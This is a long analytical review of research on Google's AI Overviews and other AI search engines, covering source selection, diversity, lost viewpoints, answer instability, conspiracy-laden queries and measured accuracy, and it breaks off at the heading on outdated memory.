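The studies disagree mostly because they compared the summaries with different sets of links. Agnoli and colleagues used the top five results, and Xu and colleagues also found that the first five links were at least as credible as the summary's sources. AI Overviews have a large advantage only when compared with a full page of about 32 links, half of them to social platforms. Grossman and colleagues compared them with fewer than nine links on average, so they would not have found this advantage.

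Studies disagree on whether AI Overviews do better than an ordinary list of ten links. Xu and colleagues found a small advantage for AI Overviews (0.034), whereas Aral and colleagues, whose first pages were probably of similar length, found a disadvantage. The two studies used very different searches. Sports made up half of Xu and colleagues' trending searches, while two thirds of Aral and colleagues' queries were questions, asked from around the world. Applying Aral and colleagues' merged categories to the top ten links that Xu and colleagues collected would show whether the method or the searches caused the difference.

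### Google's own sites

Large websites mostly appear less often in AI Overviews than in ordinary search results. Grossman and colleagues counted how often each site appeared across their queries, and most of the sites with the biggest changes appeared less often in AI Overviews. The main exceptions were google.com and youtube.com, which Google owns. The same was true when they counted only the top three sources, which Google shows without a click. Gemini 2.5 Flash also cited YouTube more than ordinary search did, but by a smaller margin.

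In data Xu and colleagues collected in spring 2026, YouTube was the most cited site, with 5.5% of all citations, ahead of Wikipedia with 4.4%. In SE Ranking's study of German health searches, which Search Engine Journal reported, YouTube was also cited more often than any hospital site.

It is less clear whether YouTube gains compared with everything on the results page. Google often shows videos in a separate block, which a count of only the ranked links leaves out. If that block already sends many people to YouTube, the summary may add little traffic. Xu and colleagues counted more of the page and found that social and video platforms as a group had a smaller share in the summaries than on the page, but they didn't compare YouTube separately.

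Google has a commercial reason to favour YouTube, where it sells advertising, but the citation counts can't show that it does so deliberately. Video instructions suit many "how to" searches, and Google presumably has easy access to the transcripts. In the tests by Kirsten and colleagues, OpenAI's models cited few social platforms and forums and relied more on company sites and encyclopedias. OpenAI has neither YouTube's advertising income nor easy access to its transcripts, so this result fits both explanations.

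The pattern is much stronger at Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine. Li and colleagues found that the sites Baidu cited most often in its Chinese summaries included its own encyclopedia, question-and-answer site and publishing platform. For the same questions in Chinese, Google's most cited sites included Wikipedia and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group.

### Sites that block Google's AI crawler

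Website owners can put instructions for crawlers in a public file called robots.txt. Google says that if they block the name Google-Extended there, it will not use the site to train future Gemini models or as a source for Gemini's answers. Google also says that the block does not affect the site's ranking in Search or whether AI Overviews can use the site.

Grossman and colleagues found by accident that Gemini 2.5 Flash never cited 21 well-known publishers, including The New York Times, the BBC, Reuters and Nature, even though both ordinary search and AI Overviews returned each of them for at least 20 queries. Gemini also never cited Facebook, Instagram, Yelp or Tripadvisor. All of these sites blocked Google-Extended, so Google appears to keep its promise about Gemini.

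AI Overviews also cited the blocking sites less often than ordinary search did, although blocking should not affect them. To test this difference, the researchers took every page that any of the three systems had returned for a query and estimated how the chance of a citation depended on the site. The reduction for blocking sites remained statistically significant after they allowed for the site's popularity and for 17 types of content, such as news or education.

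The block itself may not be the cause. Sites that refuse AI crawlers often have paywalls or strict limits on what Google may quote, and the statistical model doesn't include either. AI Overviews may also share a component with Gemini that filters out the blocked sites. Tracking sites before and after they add the block would help separate these explanations, because a paywall that was already there can't cause a sudden drop.

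AI Overviews still cite sites that block Google-Extended. Facebook, Instagram and USA Today all blocked it in December 2025, yet they were among the five most cited sites in the data Xu and colleagues collected in spring 2026. In searches about politicians, The New York Times even appeared more often in AI Overviews than in the ordinary results. A publisher that removes the block in the hope of more citations is therefore relying on a correlation, and may not get them.

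### Government, university and hospital sites

Grossman and colleagues also found that AI Overviews were less likely than ordinary search to cite government sites and .edu sites (mostly those of American universities). The same statistical model accounted for popularity and content type. For questions about politicians, congress.gov was among the sites that lost citations, while Politico and the Associated Press gained them.

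Agnoli and colleagues found a similar shift on health topics. Commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline made up a larger share of the summary's sources than of the top five results. Academic and government sources, which in this study include the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service, made up a smaller share. By contrast, Google has for years tuned its ordinary ranking to put such institutions first on medical topics.

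The loss of these institutions may also explain part of the lower quality scores in that study. One of the six criteria is whether a page has a credentialed author or reviewer, and pages published by a government or university meet it automatically. Replacing a hospital page with a commercial one could lower the score even when the commercial page is accurate.

Neither study establishes why the shift away from institutions happens. Commercial health sites often have a separate page for each narrow question, and these pages closely match the extra searches that fan-out produces. An official page that covers a whole condition might rank well for the original question but badly for the extra ones. If that is the reason, the shift should be largest for questions that fan-out splits into many parts, but outsiders can't easily test this because they can't see the extra searches. Site owners who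 write pages to suit the summary could strengthen the shift.

These losses are relative. Grossman and colleagues also found that AI Overviews were not significantly more likely to cite sites with outright problems, such as security threats.

### Diversity in one answer and across all answers

People who discuss whether AI summaries narrow or widen the range of sources often mean different things by diversity. Some mean the number of different sites that a single answer cites, and others mean how widely citations are spread across all answers. If every answer cites the same fifteen sites, each reader gets fifteen sources, but the total across all readers is also fifteen. If a hundred answers each cite two sites that no other answer uses, each reader gets only two sources, but the total is two hundred.

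Baidu's summaries mostly reuse the same small set of sites. In tests by Li and colleagues, its Chinese summaries cited 15.0 different sites on average, and Google's English summaries cited 16.7. But the overlaps they report imply that all 410 Baidu summaries together drew on only about 440 sites, while the 484 Google summaries drew on about 2,680. Someone reading a single Baidu summary couldn't tell, because its source list is nearly as long as Google's.

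Li and colleagues also summarise the difference with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every site gets the same number of citations and close to 1 when a few sites get nearly all of them. The coefficient was 0.895 for Baidu and 0.462 for Google in English. These exact values may be unreliable. Li and colleagues say they count a site only once per answer, but they also report that one site had 27.1% of Baidu's citations. Under that counting rule, no site could have more than about 7%, because an average answer cites fifteen sites. The count of distinct sites doesn't depend on the 27.1% figure and supports the same conclusion.

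For Google's trending searches in the United States, the citations in all AI Overviews combined were spread more widely across sites than the links on the first page of ordinary results. The five most cited sites received 20.0% of the citations in AI Overviews, while the five most common sites on the first page received 47.0% of the links. Xu and colleagues conclude that breadth is the main feature of AI Overview citations. However, social platforms account for half of the first-page links, so they probably also make up most of the top five there. AI Overviews would then look more diverse mainly because they cite fewer social media posts, and the gap might be much smaller without these platforms.

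The first pages of ordinary results also contained about twice as many different sites in total, 15,383 compared with 7,466, because they had four times as many links. A searcher willing to scroll and click still has more sites to choose from there.

Aral and colleagues' concern about concentration is about diversity across all answers. Their evidence is the higher share of top-1,000 sites, which the American studies don't confirm. Even a higher share wouldn't show how many different top-1,000 sites are cited or how evenly the citations are spread among them. Xu and colleagues' concentration figures address the concern more directly and point the other way, but they cover only trending searches in one country.

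Google can cite different pages each time it answers the same question, so two people who ask it may together see more sources than either does alone. The model merges the pages into one answer, so a long source list doesn't mean that every source's view appears in the text.

Checking several engines usually turns up new sources, but possibly fewer when the subject is obscure. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that the sites cited by each AI answer engine it tested overlapped little with Google's top ten. It then tested 216 queries comparing things such as brands or products, half about well-known ones and half about niche ones. For the niche queries, the engines relied on the same small set of sources. A buyer who checks a little-known product with two AI engines may therefore get two answers based on the same few reviews.

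## How many results become one answer

If one page answers yes and another answers no, a list of search results shows both snippets, and the searcher decides which to trust. A summary replaces the snippets with a single text. If the model resolves the conflict itself, as it might with the pages that recommended different seasons for a herbicide, the reader won't know that the pages disagreed.

### Plain answers to disputed questions

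Kirsten and colleagues tested this with 209 yes/no questions that people had asked ChatGPT, such as whether it is rare for K-pop songs to have fully Korean titles. To avoid questions with an obvious answer, they kept only those for which a language model put the chance of "yes" between 40% and 60%. Another model then labelled every response as affirmative, negative or mixed, with "mixed" covering answers that had conditions or took no position.

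Across the five generative engines, 55% of responses were affirmative, 19% negative and 26% mixed. The researchers labelled each of the ten organic results too, and all ten had the same label for only 16% of the questions. A searcher reading the list would therefore usually see some variation, while one reading the generated answer would get a plain yes or no about three times in four.

The 16% figure makes the list look more divided than it probably is. If each of the ten results independently had an 83% chance of carrying the majority label, all ten would match only about 16% of the time (0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.16). A snippet that never addresses the question also counts as mixed, so a list with nine affirmative snippets and one irrelevant one falls outside the 16%. The share of questions with at least one yes and at least one no among the ten results would measure conflict better.

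Questions of value get fewer plain answers, but still many. Grossman and colleagues asked Google 1,000 debate questions, such as "Should LGBT rights be protected by law?", and 33.4% of the AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no, including on whether armies should use robots and whether governments should restrict meat to slow global warming. Only 5.6% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash opened that way. Google makes both systems, so condensing many pages doesn't have to produce a verdict in the first line. The verdicts more likely come from the instructions or the short format that Google chose for AI Overviews.

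Grossman and colleagues counted only the openings, and a summary that starts with "Yes" may still give the other side further down. But Google shows only the start of long summaries by default, so the opening is the part nearly every reader sees.

Summaries also contain fewer tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", than answers written without a search. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real Google searches through several systems. Tentative words made up 2.5% of the words when GPT-4o-mini answered from memory, 1.5% when the same model searched the web, and 1.0% in AI Overviews. Words of certainty such as "always" also halved between the answers from memory and the AI Overviews, from 1.0% to 0.5%, so the figures only partly support the paper's conclusion that searching removes hedges and preserves confident language.

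A model that has just fetched the answer also has less reason to hedge than one relying on memory. Huang and colleagues didn't count the hedges in the cited pages, so their results don't show that the summaries sound more certain than they should.

### Views that drop out

Outsiders can't see every web page that Google's model could have used, so it is hard to tell what a summary left out. This is easier to study with Reddit Answers, a tool that writes replies from posts and comments on the discussion site Reddit, because anyone can look up the discussions behind a reply. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked it 10,000 questions about money, health, law, relationships and similar subjects. They downloaded the 14.7 million comments in the discussions it used, and compared the comments that reached an answer with others from the same discussion.

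Popular comments were far more likely to be selected. A typical selected comment had a higher score (upvotes minus downvotes) than 91% of the comments in its discussion, while a typical unselected one was near the middle. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of the selected ones. Selected comments were also about one sixth as likely to carry Reddit's controversial flag. After Goyal and colleagues controlled for score, position and length, controversial comments had only 26% lower odds of selection, so the preference for popular, early and prominent comments explains most of their lower selection rate.

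Some of this filtering helps the reader. A downvoted reply to a tax question may be wrong, though Goyal and colleagues did not check which comments were correct. Votes are a worse guide when a question has no correct answer, such as whether to leave a secure job, because the unpopular reply may be the one that fits the reader's situation.

The answers also lost most signs that someone was describing their own life. Words like "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the text in the quoted comments and 0.06% in the answers. They made up 0.9% of the text when OpenAI's GPT-5 answered the same questions from web searches. A comment like "This medicine made me dizzy for a week" can turn into a general statement about side effects, and the reader no longer knows that it rests on one person's experience. Reddit Answers quotes and links to some comments, so a careful reader can still find the original account.

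Similarly, AI Overviews may cite forum pages, such as Reddit threads, that contribute little to the text. Huang and colleagues split summaries into single statements and used a model to estimate how likely each cited page was to support each statement. Social media and forum pages scored 22 percentage points below the average for pages cited in the same summary, and pages with a negative tone scored 14 points below it. Wikipedia scored 5 points above it.

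The size of that gap is doubtful. The method scores each statement by its best match among a page's passages of about 100 words, so a long page has more chances to match. Huang and colleagues found that short pages trailed long ones by about 22 points under this rule, but averaging over all passages cut the gap to 1 point. Forum posts are often short, so their length may explain part of their low score. Nobody checked the study's automatic scores by hand, and a page can also score low because the summary covered a different part of the subject.

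### Topics and variety

Summaries lose less when measured by how many topics they mention. Kirsten and colleagues also applied the concept count they used for trending searches to their other queries. A language model lists the concepts in the pooled output of all the engines, and an engine's coverage is the share of those concepts that its output mentions.

The titles and snippets of the ten organic results covered 78% of the concepts on average, and the first five results were usually enough to reach high coverage. The generative engines ranged from 71%, for GPT-4o with optional search, to 78%, for Gemini. By this measure, a few paragraphs can cover about as many concepts as a full page of results. However, the concepts in a generative engine's answer and those in the organic results overlapped by only 60% to 68% per query.

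Organic search did better when it was unclear what the searcher wanted. In the tenth of queries on which the engines agreed least, the median coverage was 67% for organic results, 55% for AI Overviews and 48% for GPT-4o with optional search. Many of these queries were incomplete or vague, like "when did Queen Elizabeth" or "what is an example of inequality?". For "who is john malone at cc", both GPT-4o systems described a professor, while the other engines described a billionaire businessman. A list of results can include pages about both men, but a summary that describes only one may not help someone looking for the other.

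Searchers who open the pages find more information than the AI answers give them. In a small test of 60 queries, the full text of the organic pages covered 95% of the concepts, while the generative engines covered 50% to 67%. But the pages averaged about 27,000 characters, compared with roughly 2,300 for answers from Gemini, the engine with the longest answers. Much of the extra material was irrelevant, such as Cold War background for a question about when Tetris was created.

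Aral and colleagues reached a less favourable result with a measure they call response variety. They cut each page of results into its snippets, and each AI Overview into its sentences or bullet points. A model turned every piece into a vector e, as in the retrieval step, and they averaged the distances between all the pieces:

V = (1/n) Σⱼ [ 1/(n − 1) × Σₖ≠ⱼ (1 − cos(eⱼ, eₖ)) ]

Here n is the number of pieces. If a summary has three sentences whose pairwise cosine similarities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the distances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and V is 0.3. A higher V means the pieces are less similar to one another. AI Overviews had lower variety than the organic results in every subject category.

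Snippets come from many writers and a summary from a single model, so a summary's sentences might look alike because of their style. To test this, Aral and colleagues had a paraphrasing program rewrite every snippet and every summary sentence in a quarter of their sample, with the same settings for both, and the gap between them grew. They also replaced the model that produces the vectors with a newer one, and AI Overviews again scored lower in every category.

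These checks make it unlikely that style explains the result, but V still does not count viewpoints. The sentences of one answer all address one question, while ten snippets include side topics and pages about another meaning of the query, which raise V without adding an opinion. A page of contradictory snippets can also score low, because "the treatment works" and "the treatment does not work" share a subject and so tend to get similar vectors. The finding fits well with the coverage results if it means that summaries stay closer to one reading of the question. It is weaker evidence that they include fewer opinions.

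### Asking the same question again

Kirsten and colleagues asked Google three times whether the Spanish province of Soria borders the region of Navarre. The answer in the first AI Overview was no, which is correct, and the overview listed Soria's neighbours. Five minutes later the answer was yes, and it was yes again the next day. The border is not disputed, and a searcher who saw only one of these answers had no reason to suspect that they varied.

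The researchers repeated all 209 yes/no questions in the same way and counted how often the answer's label changed between affirmative, negative and mixed. Where an engine allowed it, they set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable next word, and zero is the least random setting.

| Engine | Changed after 5 minutes | Changed after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
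| GPT-4o with search as an option | 9% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-4o Search | 16% | 17% |
| Google AI Overviews | 17% | 16% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 27% | 28% |

These rates would probably be lower for ordinary questions, since the researchers picked ones that were hard for a model to decide. The rates also include changes from yes to mixed, which matter less than changes from yes to no. Google offers no temperature setting for AI Overviews, so the figures for them describe normal behaviour. A second round of the test gave 11% after five minutes and 17% after a day, which gives an idea of how much the figures vary between rounds.

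The rates after a day are almost the same as after five minutes, so new or edited web pages can't be the main cause. The randomness must come from the systems themselves, either from which pages they fetch or from how the model writes.

On Reddit, which posts are fetched seems to matter more. Goyal and colleagues asked each question three times, about five hours apart. For questions from large communities, 42% of the repeated pairs used exactly the same posts, and in 90% of those the two answers were nearly identical. When the posts differed, the answers were nearly identical in one of 8,657 pairs. For questions from small communities, only 25% of the repeated pairs used the same posts.

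They conclude that almost all the variation comes from retrieval. That may be too strong, because Reddit could produce the same pattern by saving some answers and showing them again. Writing alone can also change an answer. GPT-4o with optional search rarely searched for questions of this kind, yet the label on its answer changed for 9% of them at temperature zero and 18% at the normal setting.

Small changes in a query's wording alter the sources in AI Overviews. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same moment, from the same city and type of device. They then edited 200 queries without changing their meaning, by adding or removing a question mark, turning "what is" into "what's", or shortening "United States" to "U.S.". The table gives the rank-biased overlap between the two source lists, where 1 means the lists are identical.

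| Source list | Same query twice | Before and after a cosmetic edit |
|---|---|---|
| Organic results | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| AI Overviews | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The text changed along with the sources. For AI Overviews, the similarity of the two source lists and the similarity of the two texts had a correlation of 0.62, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Grossman and colleagues suggest that Google uses a lightweight model for AI Overviews, which may rely more on the exact keywords than on what the searcher means. Gemini's sources already change so much between identical runs that an edit adds little, so its small drop doesn't make it more dependable.

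Searching from a phone instead of a desktop computer changed AI Overviews nearly as much as an edit did, with an overlap of 0.53. Searching from Texas instead of New Jersey had almost no effect.

Over longer periods, the sources change much more than the topics. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their main test after about two months, only 18% of the pages cited in AI Overviews appeared in both runs, compared with 45% for organic results. Concept coverage stayed about the same. A reader who comes back to a question will probably find the same general subjects, perhaps with a different verdict and different links. These changes also make complaints harder to check because, as Southern pointed out, repeating a search may not bring back the summary someone saw.

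### Searches that contain a conspiracy theory

A query's wording can also reveal what the searcher already believes. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026), a study from the ADM+S Centre, compared neutral searches about two conspiracy theories with searches phrased as a believer might phrase them. One theory holds that the trails behind aircraft are "chemtrails", part of a secret programme to change the weather. The other holds that 15-minute cities, a planning model in which people live close to everyday services, are a plot by a global elite to monitor and control residents.

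The researchers took example queries from open forums and Google Trends, and collected the first page of Google results for a week in January 2026. The phrasing of a query notably changed the AI Overviews, particularly for less familiar claims, such as when the query was "15 minute city segregation" instead of "15-minute cities". Most summaries for the believers' searches rejected the theory, but they often just briefly called it misinformation without giving reasons.

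Chemtrail summaries rarely mentioned the conspiracy theory, but 12.5% of the summaries about 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. In one example, a search compared 15-minute cities with "smart cities control". The AI Overview explained how the two ideas overlap and added that critics focus on control, "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance".

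That example is debatable. Cities that collect data through sensors raise real privacy questions, and someone searching for smart cities and control may well be asking about those. The researchers had to judge when a summary was treating a falsehood as an opinion, and the 12.5% figure depends on those judgments.

Kasianenko and colleagues take the better result for chemtrails as proof that Google can build safeguards, which they say it should extend to newer theories. But the model may simply have done better because scientists and journalists have been debunking chemtrails since the 1990s, which gives it many good pages to summarise, and because the term has no other common use. "15-minute city", by contrast, is a real planning term with real opponents. Google replied to the study that AI Overviews "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query", which would explain why a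 loaded phrase brings back a different answer, whether or not Google has special rules for the subject.

The believers' searches also returned ordinary results that promoted the theories, in the form of YouTube videos and Facebook posts. A year-end stage of the same project had suggested that the list was less sensitive to the searcher's stance. That stage, described in *Searching for the Truth* (Kasianenko, Gardam and colleagues, 2025), used chemtrail queries based on believers' forum posts. *How Google Search and AI Overviews Respond to Query Variations* (Bruns, 2025) reports that the result pages grouped by theme and not by whether the query supported the theory. At that time the AI Overviews usually did not explicitly dispute the belief, and a summary that leaves a theory out avoids spreading it but gives believers no reason to doubt it.

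### Readers who would have stopped at the third link

Comparing a summary with all ten organic results overstates what people get from the list, because many never read past the third result. They would miss a dissenting page in seventh place, but a summary that draws on nine pages could include its view.

If each result in the yes/no test has an 83% chance of carrying the majority label, as assumed before, the top three would all match for about 57% of the questions. A searcher who read only those three would see no variation for those questions, while the generative engines gave a plain answer 74% of the time. The gap between 57% and 74% is much smaller than the one between 16% and 74%. The 57% is only an estimate, but Kirsten and colleagues labelled every result separately, so they could replace it with an actual count.

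Five snippets were usually enough for high coverage, so someone who reads only three probably misses some topics that a summary would include. When the question is clear and the pages agree, that reader gets more from the summary and loses little.

The benefit is much less certain when the pages disagree or the query has several meanings. Three links by three authors at least show the reader that there are several accounts, and the organic results change less when someone repeats the search. An AI Overview that opens with "Yes" on a debate question has neither advantage, even if it draws on more pages. The 26% of answers that were mixed show that the engines can report disagreement briefly. Aral and colleagues propose that search companies mark the claims on which reputable sources disagree, which would let a summary stay short without hiding the dispute.

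## How often summaries are wrong, and why

Google's AI Overviews gave one right and two wrong answers to the question about Soria's border, so a handful of searches can't establish how often summaries are wrong. That takes a large set of questions with known answers. *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* (Mickle, Metz and colleagues, April 2026) reports the results of such a test, run for The New York Times by Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models. Oumi put the same 4,326 questions to Google twice, and the summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Between the two tests, Google had moved its most complex questions from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3.

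### What Oumi tested

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set that OpenAI published in 2024 to test how well language models recall facts (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Human annotators wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A second annotator answered each question without seeing the first annotator's answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two agreed. The annotators also tried each question on four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept it only if at least one model got it wrong. Without web access, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the finished set correctly.

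Oumi wrote a program that typed each question into Google, expanded the summary and took a screenshot. If no summary appeared, the program waited a minute and tried again, up to several times. Other software turned the screenshot into text, and OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the text with SimpleQA's reference answer.

GPT-5 checked only whether each summary answered the question correctly. A summary that gave the right year but added a false detail still counted as correct, so the share of summaries with no errors may be well below 91%.

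The figure of 4,326 is also the number of searches, not the number of summaries GPT-5 graded. Oumi included only summaries whose links all led to a specific passage that its software could find on the cited page, and it doesn't say how many there were. The New York Times article mentions 5,380 cited sources. If every search had produced a usable summary, that would be little more than one source each, whereas the median AI Overview in Kirsten and colleagues' tests had nine links. Either Oumi counted each website once or it graded far fewer than 4,326 summaries. Even if it graded only 600, the 91% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, which is precise enough for most purposes.

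The improvement between the rounds is probably real. Oumi compared the two models only on questions that produced usable summaries both times, so a different mix of questions can't explain it. The new model is the most likely cause, although Google may have changed its retrieval as well.

### Google's objections

Google spokesman Ned Adriance said the study "has serious holes". The company objected that SimpleQA contains errors, that one AI system graded another, and that the test's questions are unlike what people search for.

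#### Errors in the benchmark

OpenAI estimates that about 3% of its SimpleQA benchmark is faulty. To check the set, Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions and then examined every mismatch by hand. They traced 28 mismatches to a problem with the question or its reference answer. Some questions were ambiguous, and on others reputable sources disagreed. For example, websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

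Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google found more problems with SimpleQA and cut it to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). The original set had 119 questions asking when Colombian municipalities were founded, so a single obscure subject accounted for 2.7% of the score. Late in the process, the researchers checked the 1,218 remaining questions for conflicting sources and removed 145 (12%).

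The 3% estimate is a better guide to the full set than the 12% figure because it comes from a random sample. The 12% figure comes from a set that Haas and colleagues had already filtered several times, and in most of those rounds they had preferred questions that leading models got wrong. A wrong reference answer makes a question look hard, so this filtering must have raised the share of faulty ones. If 12% of the full set were faulty, bad questions could account for every error that Oumi found.

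Oumi replied that each Gemini model's scores on the original and cleaned sets differ by no more than about three points. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scores are similar partly by design. The combined accuracy score that Haas and colleagues report for Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0% to 58.4% as they resolved the conflicts, then fell to 55.6% because they removed questions that every leading model could answer, to keep the test difficult.

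#### AI grading AI

A language model can usually tell whether a short answer matches a reference answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 answers marked by their automated grader and disagreed with two of the marks. The grader did worse in the check with the third annotator, where 15 of the 56 answers it marked wrong were right.

Longer answers are harder to grade. Haas and colleagues found that graders gave inconsistent marks when a response included extra information, gave a roughly correct number or claimed that the information didn't exist. AI Overviews are often several sentences long, so they probably raise the same problems. GPT-5 is a much stronger model than the one OpenAI used for grading in 2024, but Oumi doesn't publish an error rate for it. Oumi also names GPT-5 as the grader in one part of its account and GPT-4 in another.

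Google's objection to using a language model as the grader also applies to its own work, since Haas and colleagues use one. The objection is stronger when the grader must decide whether a web page supports a claim. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) had three models check the same claims against the YouTube videos cited for them. GPT-5.2 marked 12.2% to 18.7% of claims as unsupported, depending on the subject, while Gemini 3 Flash marked only 3.8% to 6.0%. This disagreement casts more doubt on Oumi's finding that many correct answers linked to pages that didn't fully support them than on the 91% accuracy figure.

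The check with the third annotator allows a rough correction for errors in the benchmark and the grader. Of the 56 answers marked wrong, the benchmark was at fault for 28, the grader for 15 and the annotator for only 13, so someone who made no mistakes would have scored about 96%. If the same faults affected Oumi's test equally, AI Overviews' own mistakes in February would come to about 5% of answers instead of 9%. The true error rate on these questions is probably between those two figures.

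#### Unrepresentative questions

One question in SimpleQA asks whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985, and Google is right that few people search for that. About a third of the questions ask for a date, and another quarter ask for a person's name. Maarten Sap, who studies language models at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that Google's objection was "somewhat valid".

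It is less clear whether a fairer sample would give a higher or a lower error rate. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* argues that the failure rate is naturally higher on SimpleQA, because OpenAI chose questions that its models had failed. But those models had to answer from memory, while a search engine can look the answer up. Annotators had found each answer on at least two websites, and Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. The questions and answers have also been public since 2024, so Google may sometimes fetch a page that reproduces the answer.

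Real searches include many simpler questions, but also requests for advice, questions about that morning's news and questions that no page answers clearly. The last three can be harder for a search engine than an obscure date in Wikipedia. Google could draw a representative sample of searches from its own records, but the computer scientist David Bader pointed out to Ortiz that the company has not published comprehensive accuracy data that outsiders have verified.

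In Google's own test, Gemini 3 without search gave incorrect information 28% of the time. The company says AI Overviews do better because they draw on search results. The 9% error rate that Oumi measured fits that claim, though the two tests are not strictly comparable. Google's newer factuality benchmark tests answers from memory and answers with web search separately. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, the results show that search tools help, but the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, was right only 68.8% of the time across all parts of the benchmark.

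### Newer models and AI Mode

Oumi has published test results only up to Gemini 3. Google launched Gemini 3.5 in May 2026, and since November its Gemini 4 Hydrogen model has handled the hardest questions in AI Overviews. The error rate on SimpleQA has probably fallen again. The Decoder reported that in tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3's. It also suspected that Google's search page ran a smaller, less capable version of Gemini 3 than the one usually tested in such comparisons. Improvements to Google's best model may therefore reach AI Overviews late or only in part.

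AI Mode has had less testing for accuracy. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, tested it together with AI Overviews from 19 May to 1 July 2026, using accounts set up as children's (*Google Search*, 2026). Both features answered the same question differently from one search to the next. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) adds that the features presented correct and incorrect answers with similar confidence and treated forum posts as comparable to medical institutions. The reviewers were looking for risks to young people, in subjects such as mental health and eating disorders, so their findings can't be converted into an error rate for ordinary searches.

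### Millions of errors an hour

The New York Times combined Oumi's result with Google's total of more than 5 trillion searches a year to estimate tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. TechSpot used an error rate of one in ten and got more than 57 million.

These larger figures are calculated as if every search produced a summary. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that half do and estimated 225 billion wrong summaries a year, or about 26 million an hour. Agarwal and Sen found summaries on 42% of Americans' desktop searches in early 2026, which would give 240 million summaries an hour, 22 million of them wrong.

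The "tens of millions" estimate still holds after correcting for searches without a summary, but it assumes that summaries are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA. The error rate was much lower in a test of very easy questions. When Kirsten and colleagues asked for the capitals of 249 countries and territories, AI Overviews made one mistake, a rate of 0.4%.

| Share of searches with a summary | Summaries an hour | Wrong if 9% fail | Wrong if 0.4% fail |
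|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no correction) | 571 million | 51 million | 2.3 million |
| 51.5% (real queries, Grossman and colleagues) | 294 million | 26 million | 1.2 million |
| 42% (desktop users, Agarwal and Sen) | 240 million | 22 million | 1.0 million |
| 13.7% (trending queries, Xu and colleagues) | 78 million | 7 million | 0.3 million |

The figure in the bottom row is probably too low, because trending queries are mostly short searches about news and sport, which seldom get a summary. The 42% may be too high for the whole world, because a few countries had no summaries when Aral and colleagues ran their tests.

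The two error rates don't set firm limits either. The 0.4% rate is based on a single mistake, and questions with no clear answer may fail more often than those in SimpleQA. Still, Google probably shows millions of wrong summaries an hour. With summaries on 42% of searches, reaching even 10 million an hour would require an error rate of about 4% on ordinary searches, and nobody outside Google has measured that rate.

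The best-supported estimate covers only obscure factual questions with one right answer. In February 2026, between one in twenty and one in eleven AI Overviews got such questions wrong.

### Where the errors enter

Outsiders can see the question, the answer and the links, but not the passages the model received. They can still often make a good guess at what caused an error, and the known cases suggest several causes. Oumi's account does not sort the wrong answers by cause, so the most common cause is unknown.

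#### Bad or conflicting pages

The best-known errors appeared in the weeks after AI Overviews launched in the United States in May 2024. Aral and colleagues recall that summaries advised people to eat rocks for nutrients and to glue cheese onto pizza. In July 2024, Domus' *How's Google's AI-powered search, Overviews, performing?* still cited the glue advice as a typical failure.

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained these answers in a company blog post at the end of May 2024. The advice on rocks came from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. Hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so there were few serious pages for the system to find. Reid traced the glue advice to a discussion forum. Google then improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited satire and humour, and limited user posts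 in answers that could give misleading advice.

Despite those limits, Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sites in Oumi's test. Facebook appeared in 7% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, a gap too small to show that it caused the errors.

Ordinary pages can also mislead AI summaries. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times article, reports that when Oumi asked in which year Bob Marley's home became a museum, the AI Overview answered 1987. A Jamaican newspaper had reported the opening in May 1986. Of the three links, one led to a Facebook post with no date for the opening, another to a travel blog that was vague about the date, and the third to a Wikipedia page that gave both years. A more capable model might have detected the conflict, but it would still have needed a better page to settle it.

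#### Misread questions

The one mistake in the capitals test was giving Atlanta as the capital of Georgia, which counted as an error because the list contained only countries and territories. A person asked the same question with no context might also have answered Atlanta, so the main fault was not mentioning that Georgia is also a country.

The engine can also answer a question as if its false premise were true. Researchers at the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public asked about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", a term they had made up. Perplexity and another AI search engine, Arc, described the theory with graphs and bogus references, according to Aral and colleagues. An ordinary search for an invented term would mostly return pages about something else, a useful hint that something may be wrong with the question.

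#### Outdated memory

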